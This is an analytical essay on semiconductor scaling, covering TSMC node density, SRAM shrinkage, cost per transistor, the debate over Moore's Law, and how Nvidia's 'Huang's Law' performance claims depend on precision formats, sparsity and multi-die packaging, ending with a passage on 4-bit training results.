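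The next step, from N2 to A14, is no faster. TSMC (2025) announced more than 20 percent higher logic density for A14 than for N2, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists the increase as 1.23 times for logic and 1.2 times for the chip. N2 went into volume production in the last quarter of 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* puts A14 in the second half of 2028, not quite three years later. At this rate, doubling chip density would take 3.8 steps (ln 2 / ln 1.2 = 3.8) of 2.9 years each, or eleven years.

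The processes in between add even less. A16, which TSMC designed for AI and other high-performance chips, moves the power supply wires to the back of the wafer, which frees space on the front for signals. TSMC says A16 has up to 1.10 times the chip density of N2P, an improved N2, and is 8 to 10 percent faster or uses 15 to 20 percent less power. The company says A16 will be ready in 2026 but expects volume production only in 2027, because the timing depends on its customers. A13, due in 2029, is essentially A14 shrunk to 97 percent of its length and width, which saves 6 percent of the area (0.97² ≈ 0.94).

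### Why on-chip memory shrinks more slowly

TSMC's "chip density" refers to a hypothetical chip that is 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog circuits. SRAM (static random-access memory) is the fast memory on the processor die used for caches. Analog circuits handle jobs such as sending signals off the chip. When TSMC first described N2 in 2022, AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* called the density gain uninspiring and pointed to SRAM and analog circuits, which were barely shrinking by then.

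If a 100-square-millimetre chip has TSMC's mix of circuits, and its logic becomes 1.6 times as dense while everything else stays the same size, the logic shrinks from 50 square millimetres to 31. The whole chip shrinks to 81, an overall density gain of 1.23 times. TSMC's figure of 1.3 for N3E is a bit higher, so either the other circuits did shrink slightly or the company weights the mix differently. Unless the other circuits shrink, the chip can't get smaller than 50 square millimetres, however dense the logic becomes.

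An SRAM cell stores one bit, usually with six transistors, four of which form a loop that holds the bit. Intel's 14-nanometre cell of 2014 took up 0.059 square micrometres. TSMC's N2 cell takes up 0.021, according to Design And Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028*. Nearly all of that reduction had happened by 2020. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the circuit-stacking company MonolithIC 3D, notes that the cell stopped shrinking at the 5-nanometre node. A square millimetre could hold 48 million N2 cells if it held nothing else. The densest memory block in TSMC's N2 paper stores about 38 million bits per square millimetre, so around a fifth of the area goes to the circuits that read and write the cells.

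SRAM stopped shrinking before logic did partly because transistors vary randomly, and the smaller they are, the more their threshold voltages differ. A cell works only if its transistors are well matched, and a processor has hundreds of millions of cells, so even a very unlikely mismatch will occur somewhere on the chip. Holt notes that this variation also directly determines the lowest voltage at which SRAM can run. Logic also had more room to shrink. Much of its recent gain in density came from using fewer fins per transistor and packing the standard building blocks closer together, whereas the densest SRAM cells already had one fin per transistor and a layout that engineers had tuned by hand.

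A14 should bring a real reduction in cell size, but it would be the only one in eight years. The Chinese news site IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026) reports that TSMC's paper for a December 2026 conference gives a cell of less than 0.017 square micrometres. That would be at least 19 percent smaller than N2's cell, which helps explain why A14's gain for a whole chip is nearly as large as its gain for logic.

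### The dispute over cost per transistor

For decades, each new node cut the cost of a transistor by about 30%. Or-Bach argued in 2014 that these reductions had ended at the 28-nanometre node, which TSMC had been mass-producing since about 2012.

Milind Shah of Google came to the same conclusion at IEDM, a leading annual conference on transistors, in 2023. Shah said the cost of a transistor had stopped falling at 28 nanometres and had been flat ever since. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes Shah's chart, which compares the cost of 100 million gates at each node with the cost at 28 nanometres and shows it level or rising. If the cost of a transistor had kept falling to 0.7 times its previous level with each generation, the five steps from 28 nanometres to 3 would have cut it to a sixth.

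Intel reported the opposite. Holt agreed that the cost per square millimetre was rising, and that the rise had recently accelerated. But he said that FinFETs and finer printing had also raised density faster than usual, enough to keep the cost per transistor on its old downward trend through the 14-nanometre node. He said the price per transistor had fallen 60,000-fold since the 4004, which is about 22 percent a year. Holt did not publish the wafer costs behind the trend, and Flamm had already found Intel's earlier figures suspiciously regular.

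Greg Yeric of the processor designer ARM questioned the pessimists' evidence at IEDM in 2015. According to *Moore's Law at 50* (McLellan, 2016), he said that all the graphs of rising cost traced back to one model-based report by the consulting firm IBS. Manufacturers publish no price lists to check it against. Yeric also thought people had often announced the end of Moore's Law too early because they judged a new node by its first results, before volume production had improved the yield.

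In his own estimates, the cost per transistor kept falling for a product that sells 100 million units but was much flatter for one that sells 300,000. The difference comes largely from design work and masks, which cost the same however many chips the customer buys. If they cost $300 million, for example, they add $3 to each of 100 million chips but $1,000 to each of 300,000. A phone maker and a start-up could therefore disagree about whether the same process lowers the cost per transistor.

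Holt and Yeric were speaking before N7, N5 and N3 existed, and Shah's chart covers eight more years. By 2023 factories had been making 7-nanometre chips for five years, so Yeric's warning about judging nodes too early no longer explains much. The cost at recent nodes has therefore probably stayed flat or risen slightly. This conclusion still rests on private estimates, and nobody outside the manufacturers can say how large any rise is.

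Wafer prices give a rough check. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Node Reportedly Set for 60K Monthly Output in 2026* (2025) passes on a Taiwanese newspaper's report that an N2 wafer could cost customers up to $30,000, 50 percent more than a 3-nanometre wafer, which puts the latter at about $20,000. Dividing the rise in price by the rise in density gives the change in price per transistor:

1.5 / 1.15 = 1.30 for a whole chip, and 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 for logic alone

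A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so the silicon costs 28 cents per square millimetre at N3 and 42 cents at N2. A design that takes 400 square millimetres at N3 uses $113 worth of wafer. At N2 the same design shrinks to 348 square millimetres but uses $148 worth. The price per transistor rises if an N2 wafer costs more than about $23,000. An SRAM cell does not shrink, so it becomes 50 percent more expensive.

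These figures are prices, so they include TSMC's profit, which is high while it has little competition. They also come from the start of N2's life, when prices tend to be highest, and the calculation leaves out yield. Still, a customer moving to N2 at those prices pays more for each transistor, whatever it costs TSMC to make. The transistor is also better, since N2P is 18 percent faster than N3E at the same power. After adjusting for that, the price per unit of switching speed still rises by about 10 percent (1.5 / (1.15 × 1.18) = 1.10).

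Makers of AI chips can easily absorb the increase. An 800-square-millimetre die would use $340 worth of N2 wafer, perhaps two or three times that after allowing for defects and waste at the wafer's edge, while Nvidia's H100 sold for $34,000. Other buyers have more reason to economise, for example by splitting a processor into several smaller dies, or chiplets, and using the newest process only for the logic. The SRAM and analog circuits, which would hardly shrink anyway, can stay on an older, cheaper process.

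### Is Moore's Law dead?

In September 2022, when reporters asked about the high price of Nvidia's new graphics cards, Jensen Huang said that Moore's Law was dead and that the idea of chips getting cheaper over time was a thing of the past. In October 2026 he told an audience in Berlin that Moore's Law had basically reached its end, and that progress now had to come from chips, systems, software and algorithms together, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *英伟达黄仁勋：人工智能正在推动人类历史上规模最为庞大的基础设施建设* (2026). This later claim goes beyond cost to how much faster computers get when only the manufacturing process changes. It also suits Nvidia, which designs chips and systems and leaves the manufacturing to TSMC.

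Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, replied to the 2022 remark within days that Moore's Law was alive and well. He expected a single package to hold a trillion transistors by 2030, up from about 100 billion at the time. Tenfold growth in eight years is a doubling every 2.4 years, close to Nvidia's pace since 2020. A good part of that growth would come from joining dies. TSMC calls A14 a "full-node" advance, a term that now covers power and speed as well as area. It promises that A14 will use up to 30 percent less power at the same speed, a larger improvement than the 20 percent gain in density.

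Samuel Moore is optimistic for a different reason. He thinks engineers could still stack several layers of transistors on one chip, even though the shrinking numbers in node names make it look as though progress must stop as they near zero. He also describes a proposal by a group of device engineers to count main-memory cells and the connections between memory and processor alongside logic transistors. The memory and connections can keep improving even when the transistors do not shrink.

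Huang's 2022 statement and Gelsinger's forecast can both be true. A package can hold ten times as many transistors while each one costs as much as before, so the silicon in it costs ten times as much. Moore's Law would then have failed by Moore's original standard, the cheapest way to make a component, and the evidence since 28 nanometres mostly suggests that it has. Buyers can still get more computing for their money if designers do more arithmetic with each transistor, and most of the improvement in GPUs since 28 nanometres has come from such design changes.

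## What Huang's Law says and how the claim has changed

At Nvidia's developer conference in March 2018, Jensen Huang announced "a new law". He said that Nvidia's GPUs had become 25 times as fast at molecular dynamics in five years, whereas Moore's Law meant a tenfold increase over the same period. This original comparison was about scientific computing rather than AI. Molecular dynamics programs calculate how the atoms in a protein or a material push and pull on one another.

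The name comes from Tekla Perry's IEEE Spectrum article on the speech, *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law*. Perry reports that Huang wanted people to count progress in chip architecture, interconnects, memory and algorithms as well as circuits on a chip. That makes the claim ambiguous, because gains from a better algorithm or a bigger machine can then be mistaken for gains from a faster GPU. Huang also compared training times for AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network, which took six days on two Nvidia GPUs in 2012 and 18 minutes on Nvidia's newest server. The server was 480 times as fast, but it had sixteen GPUs, so the gain per GPU was about 60-fold.

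### Which Moore's Law Huang compared it with

Tenfold growth in five years means doubling every 5 × ln 2 / ln 10 = 1.5 years. Huang was therefore using the 18-month version of Moore's Law, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

| Doubling time for Moore's Law | Growth in five years | Huang's 25 times, relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 32 times | 0.8 |
| 18 months | 10 times | 2.5 |
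| 24 months | 5.7 times | 4.4 |

The GPUs' lead would have looked larger against the two-year doubling that Moore predicted in 1975, so Huang did not pick the version of Moore's Law most favorable to Nvidia. But the comparison is flawed whichever doubling time is used, because Moore's Law is about the number of components on a chip and Huang was measuring how fast a program ran.

### From simulations to AI arithmetic

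The law became widely known through Christopher Mims's column in the Wall Street Journal in September 2020, which Slashdot's *Huang's Law Is the New Moore's Law* excerpts at length. Mims wrote that the chips behind AI "more than double in performance every two years". That is still the usual wording, but it is far weaker than the evidence Mims gave for it. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, had told him that between November 2012 and May 2020 Nvidia's chips became 317 times as fast at an important class of AI calculations, whereas doubling every two years would have made them only 13 times as fast. Nvidia's own wording that year was stronger. Merritt's *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote* described Huang's Law as the prediction that GPUs will double AI performance every year.

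The number 317 comes from specification sheets. Dally (2023) showed the data behind it in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk at the Hot Chips engineering conference. The K20X, a GPU from 2012, peaks at 3.94 trillion operations a second, and the A100 peaks at 1,248 trillion. The K20X figure is for 32-bit floating-point numbers and the A100 figure is for 8-bit integers (INT8), though the chart labels its whole axis as INT8. The chart covers inference (running a trained network), which usually tolerates lower precision.

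The A100 figure also assumes structured sparsity, a hardware feature that skips two of every four weights when they are zero. It doubles peak performance, but only for a network whose developers have set half of the weights to zero in that pattern. Without this feature, the A100's peak INT8 speed, known as its "dense" speed, is 624 trillion operations a second, or 158 times the K20X's speed.

For Hot Chips, Dally added the H100 to his chart at 4,000 trillion operations a second, again with sparsity, and raised the claimed gain to 1,000-fold in ten years. He estimated that smaller transistors accounted for only about 2.5-fold of that, and that lower precision and more powerful instructions accounted for most of the rest. Nvidia now used the name freely. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, called the chart an illustration of the law and reported that Dally expected the trend to continue.

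Less than a year later, at the Computex trade show in June 2024, Huang claimed the same 1,000-fold increase over a shorter period, eight years. IoT World Today reported his figures as 19 trillion FLOP/s in 2016 and 20,000 trillion in 2024. *NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture, Powering the AI Factory*, a set of slides by Wright (2024), shows that the 2016 figure is for the P100 at FP16 precision and the 2024 figure is for a GPU of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, at FP4 precision.

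Dally returned to 2012 as his starting point in a lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) at the National University of Singapore. He put the gain at 5,000-fold over twelve years, from Kepler, the K20X's generation, to Blackwell with 4-bit numbers.

| Claim | Task | Chips compared | Precision | Period | Gain | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's keynote, 2018 | Molecular dynamics | Nvidia GPUs of 2013 and 2018 | Not stated | 5 years | 25 | 1.90 |
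| Wall Street Journal, 2020 | AI inference | K20X and A100 | FP32 to INT8 | 7.5 years | 317 | 2.16 |
| Hot Chips, 2023 | AI inference | K20X and H100 | FP32 to 8-bit | 10 years | 1,000 | 2.00 |
| Computex, 2024 | AI arithmetic | P100 and Blackwell | FP16 to FP4 | 8 years | 1,000 | 2.37 |
| Singapore lecture, 2026 | AI arithmetic | Kepler and Blackwell | FP32 to FP4 | 12 years | 5,000 | 2.03 |

Four of the five claims are close to a doubling every year. The Computex claim is the exception, mostly because it starts in 2016, after several years of slower growth and just before a large jump. In Dally's data, peak speed grew only 5.4-fold from the K20X in late 2012 to the P100 in 2016, or about 1.6-fold a year. Nvidia then introduced matrix units with the V100 in 2017, and peak speed rose almost sixfold in a single generation.

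Dally said in Singapore that Nvidia had designed Kepler, its 2012 chip architecture, for graphics and scientific computing, not for neural networks. Some of the gain since 2012 therefore comes from adapting a general chip to neural networks, which a company can do only once.

### How much of the thousandfold gain is comparable

The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) checked the Computex figures and put the exact ratio at 1,053. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers accounts for a factor of four, so the gain would have been 263-fold without it. Two more adjustments make the chips properly comparable. The P100 has no structured sparsity, which takes off a factor of two, and it has one processor die where Blackwell has two:

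1,053 / (4 × 2 × 2) ≈ 66

A 66-fold gain in eight years is equivalent to multiplying by 1.69 each year, or doubling every 16 months. That is slower than the rate in Huang's chart but much faster than doubling every two years, which would give a 16-fold gain over the same period.

Whether all of these adjustments are fair depends on what the buyer wants. Lower precision is a gain if the network still gives good answers. According to *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra*, NVIDIA's newest 4-bit format, NVFP4, is often within about 1 percent of FP8 in accuracy, because small blocks of numbers share a scale factor that keeps rounding errors down. Someone running a chatbot can use the extra speed, but it doesn't help with a calculation that needs 16 bits. The second die is useful to every buyer, but it takes twice as much silicon. Dally conceded in Singapore that "we kind of cheated a little bit" by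 calling two dies one GPU. The Next Platform estimates that the price of a GPU also rose about 7.5-fold over the eight years.

The same arithmetic explains how Dally's claim grew from 1,000 times to 5,000. His last data point was originally the H100, at 4,000 trillion operations a second, and later became Blackwell, at 20,000 trillion, which is five times as many. Blackwell's second die accounts for a factor of two, and halving the precision from 8 bits to 4 accounts for another. The remaining factor of 1.25 came from everything else Nvidia did in the two years between the chips.

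### Blackwell Ultra and Rubin

Nvidia has since released two more products, Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported in August 2026 that Rubin shipments were beginning. Sales reached the expected $20 billion in the first quarter of shipments, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. By December, Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks of 72 GPUs a month, according to a company presentation in Washington reported by 박 (2026) in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*.

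The table below uses Nvidia's specifications, which for Rubin come from a copy published by Wccftech. All speeds are dense peaks in petaFLOP/s, or thousands of trillions of operations a second. Blackwell's FP16 speed is half its FP8 speed.

| | H100 (2022) | Blackwell (2024) | Blackwell Ultra (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| FP16 per package | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
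| FP8 per package | 2 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| NVFP4 per package | none | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| FP16 per die | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2 |
| FP8 per die | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| NVFP4 per die | none | 5 | 7.5 | 17.5 |

The dies are similar in size, at least up to Blackwell. Tirumala and Wong (2024) give 814 square millimetres for the H100 and a little over 1,600 for Blackwell's two dies together.

Blackwell Ultra is a weak result for Huang's Law. Its FP8 speed is the same as Blackwell's. Its dense NVFP4 speed is 50 percent higher, but with sparsity both chips reach 20 petaFLOP/s, so the newer chip brought no gain on the measure Huang used at Computex. Nvidia advertises a 7.5-fold increase over the H100, which compares 15 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits with 2 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits. At 8 bits on both chips the increase is 2.5-fold, and half of that comes from the second die. However, Blackwell Ultra was a revision on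 the same manufacturing process with the same number of transistors. It also has 50 percent more memory and computes the exponentials in language models' attention layers about twice as fast, improvements that a chart of peak arithmetic doesn't show.

Rubin does much better. Its FP8 speed is 3.5 times that of the original Blackwell from two years earlier, which is a doubling every 13 months. None of that gain comes from lower precision, sparsity or extra dies (Rubin has two, like its predecessors). At 16 bits, the gain is only 1.6-fold, or a doubling every three years. The newest generation therefore nearly satisfies the strong version of Huang's Law at 8 bits but fails even the weak version at 16.

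Nvidia's headline figures for Rubin are higher still. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists 50 petaFLOP/s for inference and 35 for training, both in NVFP4, which it gives as 5 and 3.5 times Blackwell's speed. Both multiples use the original Blackwell's dense 10 petaFLOP/s as the baseline. Compared with Blackwell Ultra, which Rubin replaces, they are 3.3 and 2.3. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), an independent reading of the specifications from before the launch, noted that Nvidia had not broken down the sources of the larger multiples. Its guess was that most existing programs would run 1.5 to 2 times as fast on a rack of Rubin GPUs as on a rack of Blackwell Ultra GPUs.

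Nvidia has begun to make claims that go well beyond the performance of a single chip. In 2026, Wccftech reported an Nvidia claim of 40 million times more compute in ten years, which would mean 5.8-fold growth a year. A Rubin GPU is only about 2,600 times as fast as the P100, even with the inference figure of 50 petaFLOP/s. The remaining factor of 15,000 has to come from elsewhere, such as connecting more chips together.

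### Hruska's three objections

Joel Hruska, a technology journalist at ExtremeTech, responded to Mims in September 2020 with "There's No Such Thing as 'Huang's Law'". He argued that the gains depended on Moore's Law, that the record was too short to establish a law, and that chipmakers would run out of easy improvements. Six years of new products make it possible to check each argument.

Dally attributes very little of the gain to manufacturing, about 3-fold out of 5,000-fold. But he counts only manufacturing's improvement to performance per watt. Smaller transistors also made room for the matrix units and other circuits that he lists under different headings, so his figure understates how much the design changes relied on better manufacturing.

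Recent 16-bit speeds support Hruska more directly. From the H100 to Rubin, the number of transistors per package rose 4.2-fold and dense FP16 speed rose fourfold, so Nvidia got slightly less 16-bit arithmetic out of each transistor in 2026 than in 2022. But the H100 had 1.5 times as many transistors as its predecessor, the A100, and 3.2 times its FP16 speed. FP8 speed also grew about twice as fast as the transistor count between the H100 and Rubin. Hruska was right that there is no Huang's Law independent of Moore's, but calling it an "illusion" goes too far, because design has repeatedly doubled the gain from extra transistors.

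Hruska's complaint about the short record was reasonable in 2020. The name was two years old, and even Dally's data covered less than eight years. Moore's first graph had covered only six years, but Moore was making a forecast. Hruska proposed waiting until 2030, when the law would still hold if it was real. Products released since 2020 provide a fairer test than the original charts, because nobody could have chosen the starting point to suit the result.

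| A100 (2020) to Rubin (2026) | Gain in six years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 with sparsity on the A100, NVFP4 inference on Rubin | 40 times | 14 months |
| Dense FP16 per package | 12.8 times | 20 months |
| Dense FP16 per die | 6.4 times | 27 months |

Doubling every year would have produced a 64-fold increase, so Nvidia's strong version of the law has fallen somewhat short, even if the move from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers counts as a gain. Mims's version, doubling every two years, has held when measured per package but narrowly failed per die. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who hold precision constant over a longer series of Nvidia GPUs, also find that growth has been slower than doubling every year.

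The third objection, that the easy gains would run out, is the hardest to judge. Mims's own column quoted an executive at the chip designer Arm who thought the law could stop holding within a decade. Several of the big steps cannot be repeated in the same form. Nvidia has already halved the length of its numbers three times, from 32 bits to 4, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Its instructions also waste little energy now. Dally says that fetching and decoding an instruction used twenty times as much energy as the arithmetic on Kepler and uses about 11 percent as much now, so removing that overhead would save at most a tenth of the energy. Blackwell's 1.25-fold gain per die at equal precision looked like the slowdown Hruska expected.

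Rubin's 3.5-fold gain at 8 bits is good evidence on the other side. In 2023 Dally also listed other options, including more efficient ways to represent numbers and skipping more of the zeros in a network. But Nvidia seems to have achieved part of Rubin's gain by favouring some formats over others. Rubin's INT8 speed is only 250 trillion operations a second, an eighth of the H100's and less than half of the A100's. The axis of Dally's 2023 chart is labelled in INT8 operations, so adding Rubin's INT8 speed would turn the line sharply downward. Few buyers will mind, since they can use FP8 instead. Still, Nvidia can shift hardware from less popular formats only until they have none left.

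## How one GPU gained a thousandfold in speed

According to Dally, the thousandfold gain between the K20X of 2012 and the H100 of 2022 had four causes.

| Cause | What changed | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | From 32-bit to 8-bit numbers | about 16 |
| Complex instructions | One instruction multiplies two small matrices | about 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | From 28 nanometres to 5 | about 2.5 |
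| Structured sparsity | The chip skips two of every four weights | about 2 |

The four factors multiply to 1,000, close to the 1,015-fold ratio of the two chips' peak speeds. This doesn't confirm the individual factors, because many other sets of four numbers have the same product. Each factor also needs a mechanism that could produce a gain of that size.

### Shorter numbers and smaller multipliers

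A multiplier circuit does long multiplication in binary. It multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other and adds up the results. Two 8-bit whole numbers produce 64 one-bit products, and two 32-bit numbers produce 1,024, or 16 times as many. The circuit's area and energy use therefore grow roughly with the square of the number of bits. An adder for whole numbers needs only one small circuit per bit, so its area and energy use grow in proportion to the number of bits.

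Dally's slides give energy estimates by the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz, along with circuit areas, for a 45-nanometre process. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. Newer processes use less energy for all these operations, so the ratios matter more than the absolute figures.

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Area (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
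| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 137 |
| 32-bit floating-point addition | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 | not given |
| Reading 32 bits from external memory | 640 | not given |

The K20X's basic step was a 32-bit floating-point multiplication followed by an addition, which takes 3.7 + 0.9 = 4.6 picojoules. The new step multiplies two 8-bit integers, which takes 0.2 picojoules, and adds the product to a running total. Because that total sums thousands of products, it needs more bits, so the addition is 32-bit and takes another 0.1 picojoules. The new step uses 0.3 picojoules in all, a fifteenth as much energy, so Dally's factor of 16 is about right for the arithmetic itself.

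Buyers see a smaller gain because the chip also has to move numbers around, and the energy this takes falls only in proportion to the number of bits. On the H100, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers only doubles the peak speed. At that rate, going from 32 bits to 8 would only quadruple it, so something else must explain the remaining factor of four.

### One instruction for 128 operations

Before a processor can do arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it applies to. Dally puts the energy this takes on a GPU at 30 picojoules, on the same 45-nanometre scale, however much arithmetic the instruction then performs. He says the figure is about a hundred times higher on a CPU, which predicts which instructions will come next and discards the work when a prediction is wrong. A multiply-add on 16-bit numbers takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead on Kepler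 is twenty times the energy of the arithmetic itself.

| Instruction (16-bit numbers) | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | With overhead (pJ) | Total per operation (pJ) | Share lost to overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 15.8 | 95% |
| Four multiply-adds | 8 | 6 | 36 | 4.5 | 83% |
| 4 × 4 matrix multiplication | 128 | 110 | 140 | 1.1 | 21% |

The energy per operation falls 14-fold from the first row to the last, close to Dally's figure of 12.5. Using less energy per operation allows a chip to run faster because it can shed only a limited amount of heat. The H100 is limited to 700 watts. At 15.8 picojoules per operation, 1,000 trillion operations a second would take almost 16,000 watts. At 1.1 picojoules, they would take 1,100 watts, and a newer manufacturing process reduces that further.

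A matrix instruction also requires fewer numbers to be read. Sixty-four separate multiply-adds need 128 input numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices involves the same 64 multiply-adds but needs only 32 input numbers, because the matrix unit uses each one four times.

### Skipping two of every four weights

Many weights in a trained network are so close to zero that removing them barely changes the output. Dally and his student Song Han showed this in 2015, but Dally then spent four or five years looking for a way to use it to speed up computation. When the zeros fall in random places, the hardware has to keep track of where they are, and that work uses up the savings. Structured sparsity solves the problem by forcing the zeros into a regular pattern.

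Dally described the procedure in his lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*. Developers train the network normally, set the two smallest weights in every group of four to zero, and then train it a little longer so that the remaining weights make up for the missing ones. The chip stores only the two remaining weights, with a short code for their positions, and uses the code to pick out the matching inputs.

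Suppose a group of weights is (0.9, 0.02, −0.7, 0.01) and the inputs are (3, 5, 2, 8). The full calculation gives 1.48. The chip drops the second and fourth weights and computes 0.9 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.3, with half as many multiplications. The extra training is meant to correct the difference.

The factor of two from sparsity is a peak figure. In *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues (2026) found that sparse matrix multiplications on Nvidia GPUs ran only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast as dense ones in their tests.

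### How much came from smaller transistors

Without the gains from shorter number formats and sparsity (skipping zeros), Dally's breakdown leaves a speedup of 12.5 × 2.5 ≈ 31. That is almost exactly five doublings in ten years, or one every two years, the pace Gordon Moore predicted in 1975. On these figures, Huang's Law outpaced Moore's Law only because of those two techniques.

But that conclusion depends on crediting number formats with the full factor of 16. If each halving of the bits counts for a factor of two, as on the H100's specification sheet, formats account for a factor of four, and the remaining gain is 1,000 / (4 × 2) = 125, or a doubling every 17 months. The factor of 16 reflects the energy used for arithmetic. The factor of four reflects the speed gained by changing the precision on a given chip, so it is a better guide to how quickly GPUs would have improved at constant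 precision. This calculation still supports the complaint by Del Sozzo and colleagues that Huang's Law inflates progress by mixing precisions, but it also shows GPUs improving much faster than a doubling every two years.

The factor for manufacturing also needs correcting, because it covers performance per watt but not the extra transistors. The K20X has 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, 11 times as many. The H100's die is about 1.5 times as large, so density rose nearly eightfold. In Singapore, Dally defended a low figure by pointing out that the spacing of the wires had shrunk slightly less than threefold between the 28-nanometre and 4-nanometre processes.

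The K20X does 2,688 multiply-adds per clock tick and runs at 732 million ticks a second. Counting each multiply-add as two operations, that gives 3.94 trillion operations a second. The H100 does about 541,000 multiply-adds per tick on 8-bit numbers at 1.83 billion ticks a second, which gives 1,979 trillion operations a second, and sparsity doubles that. The thousandfold gain can therefore also be divided into a factor of 2.5 from faster ticks, about 200 from more multiply-adds per tick, and 2 from sparsity.

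| | K20X | H100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 7.1 billion | 80 billion | 11 |
| Multiply-adds per tick, per billion transistors | 379 | 6,760 | 18 |
| Ticks per second | 0.73 billion | 1.83 billion | 2.5 |
| Sparsity | none | 2 | 2 |

More transistors and a faster clock (the first and third rows) account for a factor of 28. The other two rows, which include the shorter numbers, account for a factor of 36. Manufacturing contributed at most 28, because some of that gain came from a larger die and from tripling the chip's power. But if Moore's Law is measured by the number of components, it contributed at least the eightfold rise in density, far more than Dally's 2.5.

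### Four-bit numbers in finished networks

Number formats are the largest factor in Dally's breakdown and also have the clearest limit, since the number of bits can be halved only twice more. Even the step to 4 bits is a gain only if networks still work well with such coarse numbers.

A 4-bit floating-point number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. To fit real weights to these values, Nvidia's NVFP4 format divides the weights into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own 8-bit scale factor. If the largest weight in a block is 0.30, the scale is 0.30 / 6 = 0.05. A weight of 0.11 then becomes 0.11 / 0.05 = 2.2, which rounds to 2 and stands for 0.10. A weight of 0.01 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. The scale factor adds half a bit per weight, so the format uses 4.5 bits per weight.

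Lower precision works well for inference. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit (BF16) and 4-bit (NVFP4) versions of a language model. The 4-bit version scored 0.15 percentage points lower on average across thirteen benchmarks. The largest drop was 2.4 points, on a test of using a computer terminal, and the largest gain was 1.9 points, so much of the variation is probably noise.

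### Training in 8 and 4 bits

Training is harder because it consists of a great many small corrections to the weights, and rounding errors that lean in one direction accumulate. Eight bits are no longer a serious obstacle. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes FP8 training as widely adopted and uses it as the standard of comparison. The paper reports training a model with 12 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers, mostly weights) on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. It combines four techniques:

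- About 16 percent of the layers that do the main matrix multiplications, mostly at the end of the network, stay in BF16.
- A Hadamard transform mixes the numbers in each small group, so that one very large value does not force all the others to round to zero. With groups of four, for example, (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). Applying it to both inputs of a multiplication leaves the exact result unchanged.
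- Square blocks of 16 × 16 weights share a scale, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights.
- Stochastic rounding picks the direction at random when converting gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change. A value of 2.2 becomes 2 four times out of five and 3 otherwise, so the average is still 2.2.

Removing any of the last three made training worse. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, stayed within 1 percent of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5 percent higher. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the FP8 model 62.62 percent. On coding tests, the 4-bit model averaged 56.7 and the FP8 model 59.5.

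Nvidia has since used almost the same method at a far larger scale. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports training a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for any one token, on 20 trillion tokens. A second full run in BF16 would have been very expensive, so Nvidia switched copies of the model to BF16 at three points and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. The gap in loss between these copies and the 4-bit run averaged less than 0.4 percent. This is weaker evidence than a separate BF16 run, because the copies started from weights learned in 4 bits. The 4-bit run also became unstable at one point, but so did the BF16 copy, so low precision was probably not the cause.

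Some layers still have to stay in higher precision. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined the best parts of several methods and kept the last 15 percent of the network in BF16. When they instead put every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model into NVFP4, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, which is a reason for caution about *Full-Stack FP4* (2026). That paper extends 4-bit numbers to attention and to the optimizer (the part of the training program that updates the weights), but tests the combination on only 64 billion tokens.

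| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | BF16 | 0.84% |
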